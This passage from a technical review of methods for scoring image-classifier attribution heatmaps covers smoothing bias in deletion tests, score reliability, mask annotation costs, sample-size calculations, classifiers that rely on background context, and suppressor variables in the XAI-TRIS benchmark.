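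Song and colleagues then tested the effect systematically by smoothing heatmaps from a range of methods with two simple filters and rerunning the tests on three datasets. Out of 81 comparisons for each filter, smoothing improved the ROAR result in 74 with one filter and 76 with the other, and the ROAD result in 76 and 78 respectively. Some of the improvements were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

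The filters had no access to the network, so they can't have added information about it. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score is not in itself evidence that a heatmap is more informative. They are right, but smoothing can make the information already in a heatmap easier to use. In Rao and colleagues' mosaics, blurred Integrated Gradients heatmaps pointed to the right tile more reliably than the originals. Some of the gains in ROAR and ROAD may be real improvements of this kind. The comparison between scattered pixels and a rectangle is stronger evidence of a bias, since neither contains any information to bring out.

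Song and colleagues recommend reporting each heatmap's smoothness along with its score. Researchers could also compare each method with random holes of a similar shape, because scattered pixels are too weak a baseline for a method that marks large patches.

### How reliable the scores are

Even with a fixed procedure, the best-scoring method may change from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every image and 0 if the agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value for any version of the tests was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose rank was more stable than those of the real methods.

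When α is low, an average over thousands of images is a poor guide to which heatmap to trust for a particular X-ray. The test may still be sound, because one method may really be better for some images and worse for others.

Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and warned against generalising from it. Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Most tests again ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image, though less so on the simplest datasets. The tests also tended to correlate weakly with one another, which suggests that they measure different properties.

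The replacement value mattered less than the earlier results suggested. On ImageNet, versions of the same test with different replacement values correlated with each other at 0.54 to 0.92. Gevaert and colleagues removed at most 15% of the pixels in their deletion test to limit the effect of unfamiliar images.

The ranking of two methods could reverse from one dataset to another. DeepLIFT is a fast attribution method, and DeepSHAP builds on it but takes more computation. DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT on 60–80% of ImageNet images in most tests, but on handwritten digits DeepLIFT did better on most images in almost every test. Gevaert and colleagues therefore advise people to run the tests on their own data instead of relying on published rankings, which is more feasible when the tests need no masks.

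*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* notes that a test must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability doesn't guarantee validity. For example, a test that ranked methods alphabetically would have an α of 1 without measuring how good they are. To check validity, researchers need cases in which they already know the correct heatmap. Tomsett and colleagues tried to create such cases from simple visual puzzles, but they succeeded only for very simple models, and the results didn't match those for their more complex network.

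## What masks cost and how many are needed

Making a mask for scoring heatmaps can take anywhere from a fraction of a second of computing to an hour of a specialist's time. For ordinary photographs, the usual reference point is *Microsoft COCO* (2014), which paid online workers to outline 2.5 million objects. Every 1,000 outlines took over 22 hours, or about 79 seconds each.

Those 79 seconds cover only the drawing. According to *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021), workers also spent 28.8 seconds per object identifying the categories in each photograph and 14.4 seconds marking where the object was, which brings the total to 122.4 seconds. Three to five other workers then judged each outline, and objects with poor outlines went back into the queue.

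### Points, boxes and outlines

In *What's the Point*, Bearman, Russakovsky and colleagues (2015) timed workers marking objects in PASCAL VOC photographs, and took the times for boxes and outlines from earlier work.

| Mark | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Point on the first object of a category | 2.4 |
| Point on each further object of that category | 0.9 |
| Box | 10.2 |
| Freehand squiggle | 10.9 |
| Outline | 54–79 |

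The average photograph in this collection has 2.8 objects, and workers also have to check which of the 20 categories are absent. Bearman and colleagues estimate that marking one point per category takes 22.1 seconds per photograph and drawing full outlines takes 239.7 seconds.

The points were collected to train networks that outline objects. Points and boxes take less work to draw than masks, but they are less useful for scoring heatmaps. A point doesn't show where an object ends, and a box includes background. If the object is a circle, 21% of the box around it is background, and attribution in the corners would wrongly count as correct.

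Benenson and Ferrari (2022), in *From colouring-in to pointillism*, propose asking people yes-or-no questions about single points instead, and find that the answers can also be used to evaluate models that outline objects. The pointing game would need only one such question per heatmap, asking whether the highest-scored pixel is on the object. But each new attribution method would need new answers, whereas an outline can be reused.

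*Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) reports paying Mechanical Turk workers 2 dollars in January 2022 to label and click on objects in 20 COCO photographs. This came to about 9.92 dollars an hour, plus a 20% fee to Amazon. At that rate, an outline that takes 79 seconds to draw would cost about 26 cents, including the fee.

COCO's masks are fairly rough. *Weakly- and Semi-Supervised Panoptic Segmentation* (2018) points out that their outlines are often wrong at the edges of objects. *COCONut* (2024), which re-annotated COCO to a higher standard, found that an expert needed about five minutes per mask.

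### Correcting masks that software proposes

Semi-automatic annotation saves time by having software draw the first version. The best-known tool is Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, used to annotate photographs as follows:

1. The annotator clicks on an object, and SAM proposes an outline almost immediately.
2. If part of the object is missing, the annotator clicks on that part. If the outline includes some background, the annotator clicks there and marks the point as background.
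3. The annotator fixes any remaining errors with a brush and an eraser.

The first click can be ambiguous, since a click on a shirt might mean the shirt or the person wearing it. SAM therefore produces several outlines for a single click.

Mintun and colleagues retrained SAM on the new masks as they collected them, and the average time per mask fell from 34 to 14 seconds. They describe this as 6.5 times faster than COCO, but COCO's 79 seconds per mask is only 5.6 times as long. They encouraged annotators to move on to the next photograph once a mask took more than 30 seconds, which kept difficult objects out of the average. The average rose to 34 seconds again when annotators later worked on less prominent objects.

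Software saves more time on video because it can carry a mask from one frame to the next. In *SAM 2* (2024), annotators needed 37.8 seconds per frame when they used SAM on each frame separately, and 4.5 seconds when SAM 2 tracked the object and they only corrected its masks. *SurgSLOT* (2025) reports an increase from 3 to 26 masks per minute for surgical videos.

In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) added software that finds every object matching a short phrase, such as "striped cat". They also trained language models to check the proposed masks, so people only had to correct the failures. For photographs of food that contained the named item, annotating one phrase in one photograph took 236 seconds by hand, 205 seconds when annotators started from proposed masks, and 152 seconds with the automatic checks as well. When the item was absent, the time fell from 71 seconds to 6.

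Most of the overall speedup came from items that were absent from the photograph and so needed no mask. Someone who already knows what each photograph shows can expect to save about a third of the time. On video, annotators took 40% longer when they checked proposals than when they worked by hand, but they found 9% more objects. Meta has since released SAM 3.1, which tracks several objects in a video faster by processing them together.

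### Outlines that need an expert

Carion and colleagues acknowledge that SAM 3 has difficulty with specialised concepts such as medical terms without further training. Blurred boundaries also limit how much time SAM saves. In *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024), SAM reduced annotation time by only 33% for chest X-rays, and by more for images with sharp, high-contrast boundaries.

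Radiotherapy is a good source of data on how long experts take to outline structures, because doctors have to outline both the region to irradiate and the organs to protect. According to *Feasibility study of U-Net-based automatic segmentation of pelvic bone marrow*, outlining the region to irradiate took about 69 minutes per patient with cervical cancer, while outlining the bladder took less than 4. These outlines cover many slices of a three-dimensional scan, so outlining a structure on a single X-ray should be much faster.

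*Artificial intelligence-assisted delineation for postoperative radiotherapy in patients with lung cancer* compares manual and software-assisted outlining at three hospitals. Junior doctors working by hand took 12.4 minutes to outline the region to irradiate and 30.7 minutes to outline the organs. With software proposals, they took 7.1 and 13.4 minutes.

Whether the software saves money depends on how much there is to outline. *Economics achieved through the use of artificial intelligence–powered contouring solutions* assumes that a doctor's time costs 1,250, 2,500 or 4,000 Indian rupees an hour and that the software costs 250 rupees per patient. At the middle rate, outlining the lung region alone would cost about 520 rupees by hand and 540 with the software. With the organs included, it would cost about 1,800 rupees by hand and 1,100 with the software. These estimates combine times and prices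 from different hospitals, so they are only a rough guide.

### Errors that remain after correction

SAM can miss fine structures and add small, disconnected pieces that are not part of the object. A tired annotator may accept a mask that cuts off an animal's tail because the rest looks right. *SAM 2* compared the quickly made masks with the slow, frame-by-frame ones and counted a match if the IoU was above 0.75. All the large masks matched, but only 72.8% of the small ones did.

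Even a mask that passes this check can distort a heatmap's score. Suppose a cat covers 1,000 pixels and the mask leaves out its 60-pixel tail. The mask's IoU with the correct outline is still 0.94. If the classifier relies heavily on the tail, a faithful heatmap might put 30% of its attribution there, and its mass accuracy would fall from 1 to 0.70.

Proposals can also influence the people who correct them. *AI Improves Agreement and Reduces Time for Quantifying Metabolic Tumour Burden* compared specialists' measurements of lymphoma, which combine the volume and activity of all the tumours. The median difference between two specialists was 14% when they worked by hand and 6% when they corrected the same software's masks. The masks may have been more accurate, or both specialists may have left the same errors in place. The software didn't shift the typical total, which is reassuring, but totals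 can agree even if the outlines differ. *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography* found that assistance cut the time needed by over 80%, and warns against treating the time saved as evidence of less bias.

*SAM 2* used the slow method for its validation and test masks to limit the influence of the model it was testing. Researchers testing attribution methods could remake a random sample of their masks this way and check whether the ranking of the methods changes.

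Correcting masks more carefully doesn't help if the task calls for something other than the object's outline, such as the features that distinguish dog breeds. Existing masks of parts can sometimes solve this with little extra work. *XAI Benchmark for Visual Explanation* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reused masks of eyes and glasses from a collection of annotated faces to test a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses. These masks are closer to the evidence than an outline of the whole face.

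### The design cost of constructed data

In a constructed benchmark, each mask costs almost nothing. Arras and colleagues could have made another thousand CLEVR-XAI masks with only more computing.

Most of the work comes before the first score. Arras and colleagues had to write the software that makes the masks. They also had to rebuild the Relation Network, because its creators had not released their code, and train it from scratch on 70,000 images. The rebuilt network answered 93.3% of the standard test questions correctly, compared with the 95.5% its creators had reported. The team then ran the extra comparison on colour questions to check that the masks were valid. A benchmark for chest X-rays would need its own images, network and checks.

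Suppose this work takes one researcher a month, or 160 hours. In the same time, people could draw about 7,300 outlines at COCO's speed, 41,000 at SAM's best speed, or 770 of the lung regions by hand. If a comparison needs only a few hundred masks of everyday objects, drawing them takes much less time than building a new benchmark. But a new benchmark gives better knowledge of what the network can use, and other researchers can reuse it. Mosaics of existing photographs avoid most of the design work.

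### How many images a comparison needs

The number of masks depends on how much scores vary between images and how small a difference the researcher wants to detect. On CLEVR-XAI's simple questions, LRP and Excitation Backprop have mean mass accuracies of 0.85 and 0.80, with standard deviations of 0.17 and 0.20. If each method is scored on its own set of n independent images, the standard error of the difference between the means is

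$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.17^2 + 0.20^2}{n}} = \frac{0.262}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 110 images per method, the standard error is 0.025, so the difference of 0.05 is two standard errors, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. But 110 images are too few for a study, because if the true difference is 0.05, the measured difference will be smaller than that about half the time and won't reach the threshold.

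For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, known as 80% power, it has to be about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96 for the significance threshold and 0.84 for the power:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.17^2 + 0.20^2)}{0.05^2} \approx 216$$

Two separate sets of images would require 432 masks. In practice, researchers can run both methods on the same images, so 216 masks are enough. Pairing usually reduces the number further, because an image that is difficult for one method is often difficult for the other. If the two methods' scores have a correlation of ρ, the sum of the variances in the formula becomes

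$$0.17^2 + 0.20^2 - 2\rho \times 0.17 \times 0.20$$

The table shows approximately how many images a paired comparison needs for 80% power:

| True difference | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 216 | 110 | 46 |
| 0.02 | 1,350 | 680 | 280 |
| 0.01 | 5,400 | 2,700 | 1,100 |

A researcher can estimate ρ by first scoring both methods on a few dozen images. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of images needed. If scores vary as they do in CLEVR-XAI and ρ is 0.5, the 281 tumour scans that Zhang and colleagues collected are enough to detect a difference of 0.05 but not one of 0.02.

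The calculation assumes independent images. CLEVR-XAI has about four simple questions per image, and their scores may be correlated. If m scores from the same image have a correlation of r with each other, they count as m/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent scores. With r = 0.2, four questions count as 2.5. The effect is much stronger for video, where 100 frames from one operation count as about 1.25 independent images if r = 0.8. Masks that software copies from frame to frame take little work to make, but many of them add almost no information.

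Comparing methods within subgroups takes more images, because each subgroup needs enough of its own. If comparing two methods takes 216 images per disease, comparing them separately for ten diseases takes 2,160. Comparing more methods also raises the number. Seven methods form 21 pairs, and a simple correction for testing all of them raises the requirement from 216 to about 415 images.

### When more masks don't help

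More masks reduce random error, but they can't correct for marking the wrong region. Suppose a classifier gets a fifth of its evidence from the background. A faithful heatmap then has a mass accuracy of 0.80 against the object's outline, while a less faithful one that understates the background's contribution has 0.85. With the standard deviations above and ρ = 0.5, a study with 110 masks has an 80% chance of finding the less faithful method significantly better, and a study with 1,000 masks is almost certain to.

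For ranking methods on one task, the validity of the masks can therefore matter more than their number. At the crowd-work rate above, 216 outlines would cost about 57 dollars by hand and 10 dollars at SAM's best speed. The 47-dollar saving is small for most projects and would not justify using the faster masks if they left out parts that the classifier uses. Outlining 216 lung regions by hand would take a doctor about 45 hours, so it makes sense to test first on a small sample whether the classifier depends on the region the doctor will mark.

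## When the classifier uses the background

A low mask score can mean that the attribution method credited the wrong pixels or that the classifier relied on something outside the mask. In the simplest case, the classifier uses only one region and the heatmap shows only one, which leaves four possibilities:

| | Heatmap shows the object | Heatmap shows the background |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the object | Correct heatmap, high score | Wrong heatmap, low score |
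| Classifier uses the background | Wrong heatmap, high score | Correct heatmap, low score |

The score works as intended if the classifier uses the object, but if the classifier uses the background, the score rewards a wrong heatmap and penalises a correct one. If a classifier uses the object in 70 of 100 photographs and the background in the other 30, a perfectly faithful method scores 70% in the pointing game. Software that finds the main object without using the classifier scores 100%, although 30 of its heatmaps are wrong.

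Most classifiers probably use some of both, so it matters how much the background contributes.

### Context in photographs

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial image recognition service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, "cow" was among the top five labels, with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". Arras and colleagues mention the opposite mistake, in which a classifier labelled a green, hilly landscape "herd of sheep". The image contained no sheep, so a correct heatmap for that label has no object to match.

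Beery and colleagues also ran a larger test with camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They trained an Inception v3 network to recognise 15 kinds of animal at ten locations in the American Southwest. The network was wrong on 19.06% of new pictures from the same locations and 41.04% of pictures from nine other locations in the region.

Unfamiliar scenery is only part of the reason. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, the error rate was 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping reduced the gap from 22 to 11 percentage points. The boxes still contain a little background, and the locations also differ in lighting and type of camera.

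In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the background by cutting objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. They grouped the photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect. In one set of images, the new background came from another photograph of the same class, and in a second set it came from a random class. Both sets involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a matching background.

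A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 82.3% of the first set correctly and 76.3% of the second. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for the five ImageNet networks that Xiao and colleagues tested, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes. The researchers could not explain why the ImageNet networks depended less on the background.

Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. This shows that backgrounds contain information about the label, but not that an ordinary classifier uses it. The five ImageNet networks classified 12–21% of images correctly when given only backgrounds.

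Xiao and colleagues also tried many backgrounds for each object and found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one that made the network name the background's class instead. This figure describes the worst case. They also report that networks trained on the nine classes needed the background for about 35% of photographs, meaning that the network classified the photograph correctly but failed when the same object appeared on a random background. This second figure may be too high, because a random background can mislead a network as well as remove useful information.

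Newer models also depend on context. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including vision transformers and models trained on both images and text. They used software to erase the object from 1,137 photographs and pasted in objects from other classes. They ranked the pairings of object and background by how far apart trained classifiers place the new object's class and the original one. Accuracy was 9–19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most closely related ones. The gap remained when they controlled for the object's size and position and for visible seams.

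Six representative models averaged 13.3% accuracy when shown only the background, while guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give about 0.1%. Their accuracy was 12–16 points lower on objects with plain backgrounds than on the original photographs. Bersch and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on the object, with some support from the context.

For everyday photographs, an object's outline is therefore a reasonable first approximation of what a classifier uses, but it is not precise enough to show which of two attribution methods is better when their scores are close.

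Bersch and colleagues also found that a network can detect an object without using it for its answer. They examined a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, patch by patch. In some errors, many patches pointed to the correct object, but the network gave a different final answer. A heatmap for that wrong answer should not highlight the object just because some part of the network recognised it.

### Context in scans and recordings

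In medical data, classifiers can sometimes perform well from the context alone. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites work by Haynes and co-authors in which covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not affect the performance of some networks that diagnose COVID-19. It also cites a study of Alzheimer's disease in which classifiers reached nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of speech recordings, which may have revealed the recording conditions. In both cases, a mask of the obvious evidence (the lungs or the speech) would be a poor guide to what the classifier used.

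Deleting the background doesn't always solve the problem. Brain-imaging researchers often use software to remove the skull and everything else around the brain, a step called skull-stripping. According to *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, this step improves accuracy but steers networks towards features that the processing introduces, such as the volume of the brain. *An Unexpected Confounder* found that networks use the shape of the brain when they classify scans from different databases. A mask of the whole brain would not reveal this, because a heatmap that follows the brain's outline can still lie largely inside the mask.

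### The argument that masks grade the classifier

*Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2023) argues that comparing heatmaps with human masks mainly evaluates the classifier, not the attribution method. It opens with a 2016 remark by Samek and co-authors that a heatmap "always represents the classifier's view" and need not focus on the object.

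They tested the argument on the chest X-rays and radiologists' masks that Saporta and colleagues had used. First they trained a DenseNet-121 network to recognise 14 findings. Then they trained it further with a loss that has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \lVert g(x) - M(x) \rVert^2$$

The first part of the loss penalises wrong diagnoses. In the second, g(x) is the Grad-CAM heatmap for scan x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, M(x) is the mask, and α sets the balance between the two parts. This loss pulls the heatmap into the mask. For a third version of the network, they replaced M(x) with 1 − M(x), which pushes the heatmap out of the mask.

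The table shows the results for atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses, and for enlargement of the cardiomediastinum, the area around the heart. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random scan with the condition higher than a random scan without it.

| Condition | Network | AUC | Hit rate (pointing game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | Original | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atelectasis | Heatmap pulled into the mask | 0.84 | 0.58 |
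| Atelectasis | Heatmap pushed out of the mask | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Original | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Heatmap pulled into the mask | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | Heatmap pushed out of the mask | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Grad-CAM was used on all three networks, and the networks were similarly accurate, yet the hit rate for the enlarged cardiomediastinum ranged from 0 to 0.93. A low score on one network is therefore weak evidence against Grad-CAM. Baniecki and colleagues argue that the classifier may also explain the low mask scores from which Saporta and colleagues concluded that heatmaps are unreliable for interpreting medical classifiers.

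However, the experiment doesn't show that the networks came to rely on different parts of the scan. The loss acts on the heatmap, and Baniecki and colleagues point out that earlier work had already changed heatmaps without reducing accuracy. They could have checked whether the networks relied on different regions by covering the diseased area and measuring the effect on each network. The networks may have learned to use different regions, in which case the score reflected what the classifier used, as the argument says. Or they may still use the same regions and only produce different heatmaps, in which case at least one heatmap is wrong.

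The second possibility is also a problem when masks are used to audit classifiers. If a hospital checks whether a classifier's heatmaps fall on tumours, a supplier could mislead the hospital by training the classifier to produce such heatmaps.

The experiment also doesn't establish that mask scores depend mainly on the classifier, because it varies the network and keeps the method fixed. Baniecki and colleagues ran a broader test with three types of network, with and without pre-training on medical images, and four other attribution methods. They compared mass accuracy between networks trained to pull the heatmap into the mask and networks trained to push it out. The difference was below 0.1 in 20 of 23 cases and never more than 0.17, and its size depended on both the network and the method. In CLEVR-XAI, by contrast, changing only the method on a single network moved mass accuracy from 0.09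 to 0.85. The two experiments are too different to compare directly, but together they suggest that a mask score depends on the combination of classifier and method.

### Better mask scores on brain tumours

A better mask score is hard to interpret when labels can be predicted from the background, as a study from October 2026 shows. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour on MRI scans. They used a public collection of 3,064 slices from 233 patients, in which radiologists had outlined every tumour. According to *An automated deep learning framework for brain tumor classification using MRI imagery*, the scans come from two Chinese institutions and show 1,426 gliomas, 930 pituitary tumours and 708 meningiomas.

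One ResNet-50 had ordinary training. Another had the same training plus Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), which rewards a network for giving matching heatmaps when an image is flipped or cropped. It works in three steps:

1. Compute the Grad-CAM heatmap for a scan, then flip or crop the heatmap.
2. Flip or crop the scan in the same way and compute a new heatmap.
3. Reward the network if these two heatmaps resemble each other more than the first one resembles the heatmaps of other scans.

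CGC never uses the tumour masks, so the comparison is fairer than one with a network trained on them, although CGC's training still acts on the heatmaps.

The researchers divided the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so no patient's scans appeared in both training and testing. Besides the pointing game, mass accuracy, insertion and deletion, they used IROF, which removes whole segments of the image in order of their average attribution. The table gives the averages over the five groups:

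| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | Higher |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% | Higher |
| Mass accuracy | 11.17% | 18.01% | Higher |
| Insertion area | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion area | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| IROF | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

Both mask scores improved, as did insertion, but deletion got worse and IROF stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better agreement with tumour masks should not count as evidence of greater faithfulness, and that researchers should report the two separately.

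The conclusion is sound, but the mask-free results are weak evidence either way. The insertion and deletion areas each changed by 0.05, while their standard deviations across the five groups of patients were 0.06 to 0.07, so the true changes could be zero. Comparing these areas between two networks is also risky, because a network that tolerates missing pixels well will have a larger deletion area for any heatmap, even a random one. Removing pixels in random order from both networks' inputs would have shown how much of the difference was unrelated to the heatmaps.

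The collection of scans also has a known flaw. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified its tumours with high accuracy without any information about the tumours themselves. A full MRI scan consists of many slices, and the collection contains only selected ones. They propose that the cause is how radiologists chose these slices. The pituitary gland, for example, sits at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show a pituitary tumour will tend to show the anatomy around it, which a network could learn to recognise instead of the tumour.

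This result shows that the class can be predicted from the background, but not that either of the two ResNet-50 networks used the background. CGC made the heatmaps more accurate if the networks relied on the tumour, but if they relied on the surrounding anatomy, it may have made the heatmaps less accurate even though their mask scores improved.

Both networks classified over 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the pointing game result was only 7% with ordinary training and 13% with CGC. The networks may have used the anatomy, or Grad-CAM may have been too coarse. The last stage of a standard ResNet-50 divides a scan of 384 by 384 pixels into a grid of 12 by 12 cells, each 32 pixels wide. Mass accuracy on these tumours rose from 3.2% to 5.1%, but without the tumours' average size a reader can't tell whether either figure is better than chance.

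It would be more direct to remove the marked region and compare the effect with that of removing other regions of the same size. *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) did this for photographs in which people had marked the evidence for labels such as "diagonal" or "triangle". Deleting the marked regions affected the classifier much more than deleting random regions of equal area, so the classifier did use them to some extent. But this test can't show that the mask has the right borders, because deleting an overly large region or the whole image could have an even larger effect.

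On brain scans, this test would have the usual weaknesses of deletion. The blacked-out region could reveal where the tumour had been, and removing the tumour might not change the prediction if the surrounding anatomy was enough for the diagnosis.

### Background that cancels noise

A classifier can benefit from the background even when the background by itself gives no information about the label. For example, part of a photograph's background may show how strong the light was, and a network could use this to correct the brightness of the object. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable because it helps a model suppress noise in another feature.

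A model with two inputs is enough to show the problem. Let s be the signal, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Let n be random noise that is independent of the class and has a mean of zero. The inputs and the model are

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad f = x_1 - x_2 = s$$

The model predicts the first class if f is positive, so it is always right. If the noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the sign of x₁ alone gives the right class only 63% of the time. A model that uses x₂ alone does no better than chance.

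Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, say that x₂ should not be in the ground-truth mask. They count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the label, or if the researcher built such an association into the data. But if the mask is meant to show what the model used, it should include x₂, because the model subtracts x₂ every time. Arras and colleagues similarly hold that explanations should explain the current decision, even if it depends partly on context or on biases in the data.

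For example, if s = 1 and n = −3, then x₁ = −2, x₂ = −3 and f = 1, so the model correctly predicts the first class. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ an attribution of −2 and x₂ an attribution of +3. A heatmap of positive attributions would show only x₂.

A doctor who saw that heatmap would think x₂ was evidence for the diagnosis, although it is unrelated to the disease. The attribution to x₂ is −n, so it can be as large as the noise. This supports Clark and colleagues' warning that people may draw false conclusions about which features are related to a medical outcome. They cite a 2023 analysis by Wilming and co-authors, which used a similarly small linear example to show that many popular methods can give suppressors arbitrarily high importance.

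But there is also a reason to include x₂ for the same input. Replacing x₂ with zero changes the output from 1 to −2, so the model predicts the wrong class. An engineer trying to predict when the classifier will fail needs to know this. If the part of a photograph that reveals the lighting is covered, the classifier may misclassify the image, and a heatmap limited to the object would not show this risk.

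Clark and colleagues also refer to an approach that avoids crediting suppressors, the activation pattern, which builds on work that Haufe and co-authors published in 2014. Instead of asking how an input affects the output, it measures how each input varies with the output across the data. In the example, the covariances are

$$\mathrm{cov}(x_1, f) = \mathrm{var}(s) = 1, \qquad \mathrm{cov}(x_2, f) = \mathrm{cov}(n, s) = 0$$

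so x₁ gets all the credit. The drawback appears if a third input, x₃ = s, is added and the model ignores it. Its covariance with the output is also 1, so the activation pattern credits it as much as x₁. If x₃ were the timestamp on an X-ray, the pattern would highlight it whether or not the classifier used it. An activation pattern can thus show where information about the output is, but it can't answer the engineer's question.

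### Testing for suppressors with XAI-TRIS

Clark and colleagues built XAI-TRIS to find out how suppressors affect attribution methods on problems that a linear model can't solve. The images are 64 by 64 pixels and in shades of grey. Each contains one or two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes familiar from the game Tetris, mixed with a background. There are four tasks:

- **Linear:** a T shape near the top left means one class, and an L shape near the bottom right means the other. The image is a weighted sum of shape and background.
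- **Multiplicative:** the shapes and positions are the same, but the shape multiplies the background instead of being added to it.
- **Rigid:** the T or L can appear anywhere in the image, turned by any multiple of 90 degrees.
- **XOR:** both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match.

The masks contain the pixels of the shapes. In the linear and multiplicative tasks, they cover both shape positions, because the absence of a T at the top left is as informative as the presence of an L at the bottom right.

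Each task comes with three backgrounds. The first is white noise, in which every pixel has an independent random value. The second is white noise smoothed by a filter that blends neighbouring values, so the background around a shape resembles the background under it. A model can therefore estimate the noise under the shape from the surrounding pixels and subtract it, just as the two-input model subtracts x₂. The third is photographs from ImageNet.

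The models seem to use the smoothed background in this way, judging by their accuracy. In the linear task, the linear model classified 89.7% of images correctly with white noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the shape was fainter in the smoothed images (a weight of 0.02 compared with 0.03). The total strength of the background is the same in both cases, so the model probably did better because smoothed noise is easier to cancel.

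Clark and colleagues tested sixteen attribution methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, using 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. They kept only images that every suitable classifier classified correctly. For comparison, they included two edge detectors, random scores and the image itself. They scored each method with forms of rank accuracy and mass accuracy, and with the earth mover's distance, which measures how far attribution would have to move across the image to match the mask.

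Attribution methods usually scored lower with smoothed noise than with white noise. The difference in mass accuracy was clearest in the rigid task. With smoothed noise, a simple edge detector did better than nearly every attribution method in the rigid and XOR tasks. No method was best overall, and results varied greatly between classifiers with similar accuracy. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well in the linear task and best in XOR, but less well when the shapes moved.

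Clark and colleagues attribute the lower scores with smoothed noise to suppressors, which is plausible, but some of the drop may come from fainter shapes. They adjusted the weight of the shapes so that the classifiers reached at least 80% accuracy, and often chose different weights for different backgrounds. The weight was 0.575 with white noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise in the rigid task, and 0.64 and 0.04 in the multiplicative task. Only the XOR task used the same weight, 0.1, for both.

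An edge detector does well when a sharp-edged shape lies on a smooth background, because the shape has the only edges in the image. The success of the edge detectors is therefore also less of a problem than it seems.

### Whether suppressors belong in the mask

The XOR task exposes a weakness in Clark and colleagues' rule. In one class, the T and the L are both bright or both dark, and in the other, one is bright and one is dark. All four cases are equally common, so each shape is bright in half the images of each class. Like x₂, neither shape is associated with the label by itself, but the two together determine the class.

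Requiring features to be informative individually would leave the XOR masks empty, but accepting features that are informative only in combination would also admit suppressors, because x₂ determines the class once x₁ is known. When x₁ is 4, for example, x₂ = 3 means the first class and x₂ = 5 means the second. Clark and colleagues can keep the XOR shapes in the mask because their rule also accepts associations that the researcher built in. A better justification would be that the label determines how the shapes look but doesn't affect the noise. This distinction concerns how the data were generated, though, and a model can't be expected to ignore the noise if using it improves its predictions.

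The best argument against including x₂ is that a heatmap has only one number per feature, so it can't show that x₁ provides the evidence while x₂ corrects it. Even a signed heatmap doesn't help, because the +3 for x₂ in the example looks like support for the class. A viewer would have to know how the two features work together, and attribution scores don't contain that information.

A test of faithfulness should still include x₂ in the mask, because the model uses it and fails without it. A method that gives x₂ no credit may keep a doctor from drawing a false conclusion about the disease, but it also hides part of how the classifier works. The lower XAI-TRIS scores with smoothed noise are therefore evidence that heatmaps are a poor way to learn which features are related to a label, not that they misrepresent the model.

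The white-noise images avoid most of this disagreement. Their background is unrelated to both the label and the noise under the shapes, so a well-trained model should not use it. Attribution to that background is therefore an error on either view, unless the model has learned chance patterns from its training images.

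## Hidden correlations in constructed benchmarks, and how to rule them out

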